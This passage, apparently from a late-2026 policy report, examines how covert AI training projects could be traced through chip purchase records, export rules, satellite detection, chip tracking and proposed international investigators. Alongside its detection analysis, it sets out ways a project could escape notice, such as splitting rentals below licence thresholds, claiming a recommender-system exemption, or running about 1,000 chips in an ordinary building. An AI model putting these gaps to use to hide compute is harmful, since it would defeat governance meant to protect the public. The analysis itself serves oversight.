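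RiCloud belongs to a company in Shenzhen. According to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026), it recently agreed to lease $120 million of Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whisky company that made $609,000 in profit last year. The lease is worth almost 200 times that profit, so a lender or supplier would have good reason to ask who would use the servers. The lease may have an innocent explanation, such as a move into a new business. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

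The US put Inspur, a Chinese technology company, on its export blacklist in 2023. Inspur then renamed its California subsidiary Aivres, which kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*. Aivres itself was not on the blacklist. *The New York Times* used trade records to trace at least $5.6 billion of Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Asia Times reports that the exports included more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips, and that the servers' eventual users included ByteDance and Alibaba.

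In one case journalists traced the equipment to a user. Aivres's servers went to a company in Jakarta, which rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips to INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

These are fairly good examples of discovery through records, since the filings and trade data revealed connections that the US government had not acted on. But the companies used their own names, and RiCloud was on Nvidia's list of preferred partners. A secret project could rent through a company with no visible link to its owner.

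The law changed shortly before the CBS report. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control office, said its new rule was meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter has needed a licence since 19 November if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

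The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. INF Tech's rental in Jakarta would be about seven times the limit.

The rule gives exporters and data centres a reason to ask who ultimately owns each large customer, so it should create new records. It has the same weakness as a bank's check on beneficial owners, because the exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the Chinese customer. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that companies put an unusually high number of Nvidia chips up for sale soon after the announcement, probably because they had planned to serve Chinese users.

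Renting computing power abroad also has a serious drawback for a state hiding an AI project. The operator can measure how much the customer uses, and the host government can search the data center or shut it down.

### Money inside the state

State funding for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would rarely pass through a foreign bank. It would be a small part of a large country's military budget, and most of the officials who could see the entry would be the ones keeping the project secret. The spending would be legal unless the state had promised to declare such projects.

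A project's money is easier to trace when it is spent outside the small group that knows the project's purpose. The project needs builders, electricians, equipment suppliers and technicians, and some of them may work for private companies that keep their own accounts. Public bodies may also advertise what they want to buy, as in the Chinese procurement notices that C4ADS searched. Several Chinese chip makers plan to sell shares, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to contain better figures on revenue and shipments.

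State ownership can show up in company records too. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported in December that the Chinese government partly owns one of Nvidia's main partners in Southeast Asia.

But these leaks come from organisations that had ordinary reasons to publish, and a state can exempt a secret project from tenders and avoid using a listed company. Contractors can't be relied on to reveal a project either. The builders of Iraq's plant at Tarmiya were suspicious, but its purpose stayed secret until after the war.

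### How small a project can investigators find?

*How to Catch a GPU*, the July 2026 study by Koopmanschap and Barten, examined how detection changes with the size of a data centre. The table adds the cost of the servers, based on the price quoted earlier of about $253,000 for eight H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Servers | What is visible from above | What has similar power use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
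| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | $3.2 billion | A very large cooling plant | Large data centres, smelters, cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $316 million | Cooling towers, unusual for such a small building | Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus factories and large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $32 million | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals and cold stores |
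| 100 | 0.1 MW | $3 million | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses |

They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. A site that size fits in about 2,000 square metres but gives off as much heat as a much larger building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

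Detection is much less likely below that size. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to determine the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A state trying to hide an AI site could generate its own electricity to stay out of a utility's records, or build underground to avoid satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this is uncertain because nobody has studied active concealment closely.

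Hiding an AI project makes it slower and less efficient. Huawei's chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so a project that avoids foreign chips needs a larger site and more cooling. Private power plants take time to order and build. A project can also divide its training among many small sites, but the chips must exchange results constantly, and the slower links between sites usually reduce efficiency. These drawbacks might delay a commercial developer enough for a competitor to finish first, but a government that cared more about secrecy than speed could accept them.

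### Why better algorithms make the search harder

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed for some dangerous capability halves every year. A project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in a little over three years, and its server bill would fall from $3.2 billion to $316 million. After about three more years it would need 1,000, and satellites would probably miss it even if nobody hid it. With faster chips, the project could buy even fewer.

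An agreement that aimed to prevent the capability would have to keep lowering its limit. Existing proposals already differ a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans on training runs that start at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 working at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so over nearly ten months (2.5 × 10⁷ seconds) it performs 10²². The number of H100s needed to reach each limit in that time is:

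10²⁷ / 10²² = 100,000

10²⁴ / 10²² = 100

Investigators would have to find a project that uses as much electricity as one of a power station's largest customers under the loosest ban, and one small enough to fit in a shipping container under the strictest.

### What purchase records add, and where everything fails

Purchase records are most useful against a project that spreads its chips across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably, but the project would still have to acquire 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres partly for this reason. If one company placed all the orders, its supplier's records would show the total, however many sites received the chips. The total would be harder to work out if the orders came from twenty unconnected buyers.

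Analysts can also use records to explain what other methods find. A satellite image may show a building with unusually heavy cooling, while a delivery note can show that servers went there. There may be only a few thousand candidate sites of 10 MW or more worldwide, few enough for analysts to check each one against permits, ownership records and orders. If a site generates its own power, the utility will have no record of it, but a turbine maker might. Informants can say what a site is for, which neither an image nor an invoice reveals. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and defectors helped reveal Iraq's enrichment effort.

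It is tempting to assume that several imperfect methods add up to a good one. If four methods each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a project, and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 76 percent of the time:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

If they all failed on the same projects, the chance would stay at 30 percent. The failures probably overlap, because a small site has less cooling, uses less power, makes fewer purchases and employs fewer potential informants. State control also makes them overlap, because a government that can keep a data centre out of the utility's files can usually keep it out of customs and bank records too.

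A state project would be hardest to detect if it ran about 1,000 H100-equivalents in an ordinary building, used domestic chips or ones bought years earlier, and employed a few trusted people. Foreign banks and customs services would have no new records of it, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. Unless someone inside talked or spies intercepted a message, outsiders would probably not know to look for it.

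## Who would have the authority and the data to trace a covert AI project?

Even a project that left plenty of records abroad could stay hidden if nobody had the right to collect and compare them. Governments spent decades building such rights for tracing nuclear weapons programs. They have built far fewer for AI, and most of those come from American law on chip exports.

### What weapons investigators had

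| What made tracing possible | For nuclear weapons | For AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed prohibition | The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty; UN resolutions on particular countries | No international one |
| Lists of controlled goods | Lists that supplier countries agree among themselves | A US list of advanced chips; controls on chip-making machines |
| Named offenders | UN and national sanctions lists | The US export blacklist, which includes Sophgo and Inspur |
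| Duties on banks and exporters | Freezing listed assets, obtaining licences, reporting suspicions | Chip licences and, since November, ownership checks by data centres; no special duty on banks |
| A body that publishes findings | The UN Panel until 2024, then the MSMT | None; researchers, journalists and prosecutors publish what they find |

The lack of a legal prohibition probably matters most. When a Chinese university buys a smuggled H100, its bank in China has no crime to report. Dutch officials had a similar problem with Khan's rotor tubes.

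### American powers at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips, keeps the export blacklist and sends officers to check on foreign buyers. In fiscal 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to cover every dual-use product the US controls. A Senate bill would give it $414.2 million for fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but Congress has not enacted the bill. The proposed budget is still less than the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes protests from both parties against proposed cuts to the bureau.

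More funding would not help if officials preferred not to investigate. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips.

BIS does not routinely see bank payments. In guidance of October 2024, it asked banks to check customers against its lists and warned that banks break the law if they knowingly finance an illegal export. It did not expect them to check most payments before they went through. Suspicious transaction reports go to the Treasury's FinCEN, which received about 4.6 million in fiscal 2023. The 2023 keyword for export control evasion helps analysts find the relevant ones. FinCEN can also ask thousands of banks at once whether they hold an account for someone suspected of money laundering. This is very useful against a known reseller, but investigators need a name first.

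The licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil has been in force since 19 November. The government issued it without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so the details may change. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

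The ownership checks are probably the most useful part of the rule for investigators. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also requires them of foreign chip factories. Cloud companies had less reason to make these checks before, because BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters that use the exemption for American-owned companies in the five countries must report certain information.

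The rule also has gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. A customer could claim to run such a system and train a secret model on the same servers. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit of about 760 H100s applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, and no operator would exceed the limit as long as each had few other Chinese customers.

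#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which was not yet law on 4 December, would help investigators follow chips after they leave the US. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke in November of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but both houses still have to vote and the president has to sign.

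The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The draft allows inspections, written assurances from companies, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The choice among these matters a great deal. For example, non-working replicas like those in the Super Micro case could not have answered a signal. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a computer in Kuala Lumpur, about 3,800 kilometres away. A faster reply would rule out Shanghai, unless someone had copied the chip's secret key. A chip that its owner kept offline would not reply at all.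 A missing reply might therefore be a warning sign, but it might also mean that the chip was broken or in storage.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the US to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reports. This suggests that at least some tracking is practical. Neither the act nor Nvidia's requirement seems likely to locate chips already smuggled to China, and neither covers Huawei's chips.

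### Three designs for an international investigator

The reach of American law over a covert AI project abroad depends on the project's use of American technology, and other governments have no duty to accept the US government's findings. If states agreed to limit AI, they would need someone other than the United States to investigate suspected violations.

| Design | Access to data | Exposure to a veto | Credibility with the accused state |
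|---|---|---|---|
| UN-style panel | Weak: public records and whatever governments volunteer | High | Fairly good, if one of its own experts signs the report |
| Coalition of willing states | Good on foreign sales, poor inside the accused state | None from outsiders, but an important member could leave | Low |
| Treaty body | Potentially the best: declarations, inspections and intelligence | Depends on how members vote | Potentially the best, if the state helped to write the rules |

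A UN panel would be least useful for investigating the largest projects. Most of the leading AI developers are in the US and China, which are both permanent members of the Security Council. Either could block the creation of a panel or veto its renewal, as Russia did with the Panel on North Korea. A panel could still investigate a smaller country that no permanent member wanted to protect, but it would depend on other governments to answer its requests for information.

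A coalition could start more quickly, and its members could compare invoices, licences and customs entries that no single government has all of. The most useful members would be places that make or forward chips, such as Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, none of which belongs to the MSMT.

Southeast Asian governments also have to consider their data centre businesses, which CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes as booming. The US is already pressuring these governments, and its Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. A government that cooperates under threat may hand over only what it has to. China could also dismiss any finding by calling the coalition American-led, as North Korea did with the MSMT.

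*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty body. The US and China would be the first members of its executive council, which could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

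Under the draft, the technical body would share the search with the member states' intelligence and police agencies, which would work together to locate existing chips using supply chain records, mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers and their own secret sources. The agreement would also support separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, so each country could keep looking even if the council were deadlocked. A deadlock is possible because neither of the two founding members could outvote the other.

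Sharing intelligence is difficult because an accusation can reveal its source, a risk that also delayed action against Khan. The draft's challenge inspections may partly solve this, since a state could ask inspectors to visit a particular building without explaining how it learned about it, although the choice of building might still reveal the source. The body would also need analysts who could test the intelligence states gave them, as the IAEA did with the forged Niger uranium papers.

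China would have more trouble dismissing a finding from inspectors it had helped appoint than one from a coalition. But the draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Until it does, a coalition is the most realistic of the three options, and it would be better at tracing smuggled chips than at finding a state's domestic project.

### Making cloud companies check their customers

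An investigator who followed chips to a data centre would still need to know who was using them. Arnold, the former UN expert, wants cloud companies to verify who rents large amounts of computing power. In January 2024, the Commerce Department similarly proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

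Such a scheme could work much like a bank's checks on a new customer. For rentals above a set amount of computing power, the provider would identify the company and its beneficial owner and ask what the computing was for. It would add up rentals by related accounts, keep the records for some years, and report customers whose use did not fit their stated business. Providers have an advantage over banks because they can measure how much computing a customer uses, and can often distinguish a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks from a service that answers the public's questions.

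The November rule covers only customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, so it would not expose a British or American company hiding a project from its own government. A check on all large customers might expose one, but it would not catch a state that owned the data centre, and a front company could still name a stand-in as its owner. A customer might also split its rentals among several providers, so someone would have to compare the providers' reports.

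### Objections and safeguards

Companies worry first about their commercial secrets. Chip orders and cloud bills would show a competitor how fast an AI developer was growing and where its servers were. The draft agreement acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. It proposes tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could distinguish permitted from forbidden uses, so that inspectors would need to see less. Until members developed these mechanisms, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

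To protect privacy, proponents suggest thresholds that exclude most people, and Arnold would let banks pool only disguised customer data. A limit of 760 H100s would exempt nearly every university laboratory and small business, but a strict agreement would cover more of them. The draft bans groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need only about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, the point at which a training run requires approval. The loss of privacy would probably grow as better algorithms pushed the limits lower.

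Banks might respond to new duties by closing the accounts of anyone who looked risky. The test in the earlier example flagged about 111 innocent importers for every front company, so a bank that closed all the flagged accounts would hurt many small traders. The FATF says banks should judge customers case by case instead of cutting off whole groups. That takes time and advice, which businesses may find hard to get. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* describes rising penalties and less government training. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, proposes four steps to keep the burden on companies manageable. Banks would have less reason to drop lawful customers if the law protected those that check properly, as Arnold recommends for banks using AI systems.

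Investigators risk suspecting people for their nationality, because Chinese ownership is what American investigators most often look for. The US Justice Department ended its "China Initiative", a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it treated people of Chinese descent unfairly. The November rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is a better test than anyone's surname or passport, and officials are to judge licence applications for data centres with Chinese users case by case. Investigators could also follow the MSMT's practice of letting those concerned respond before publication. Most Chinese-owned companies are not smuggling anything, so ownership should count for little without other evidence.

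Finally, a government could use the system to help its own companies. Under the November rule, a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American-owned rival in the same city can import without one. The Trump administration issued the rule on the day the president left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, and The Straits Times observes that he often makes technology threats before such meetings. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the rule was meant to gain bargaining power. The Commerce Department cites the risk of diversion to justify the five-country requirement, and foreign companies can object during the comment period. The treaty draft offers a stronger safeguard, because its limits would also bind American developers, and it accepts that the US would give up its lead in AI.
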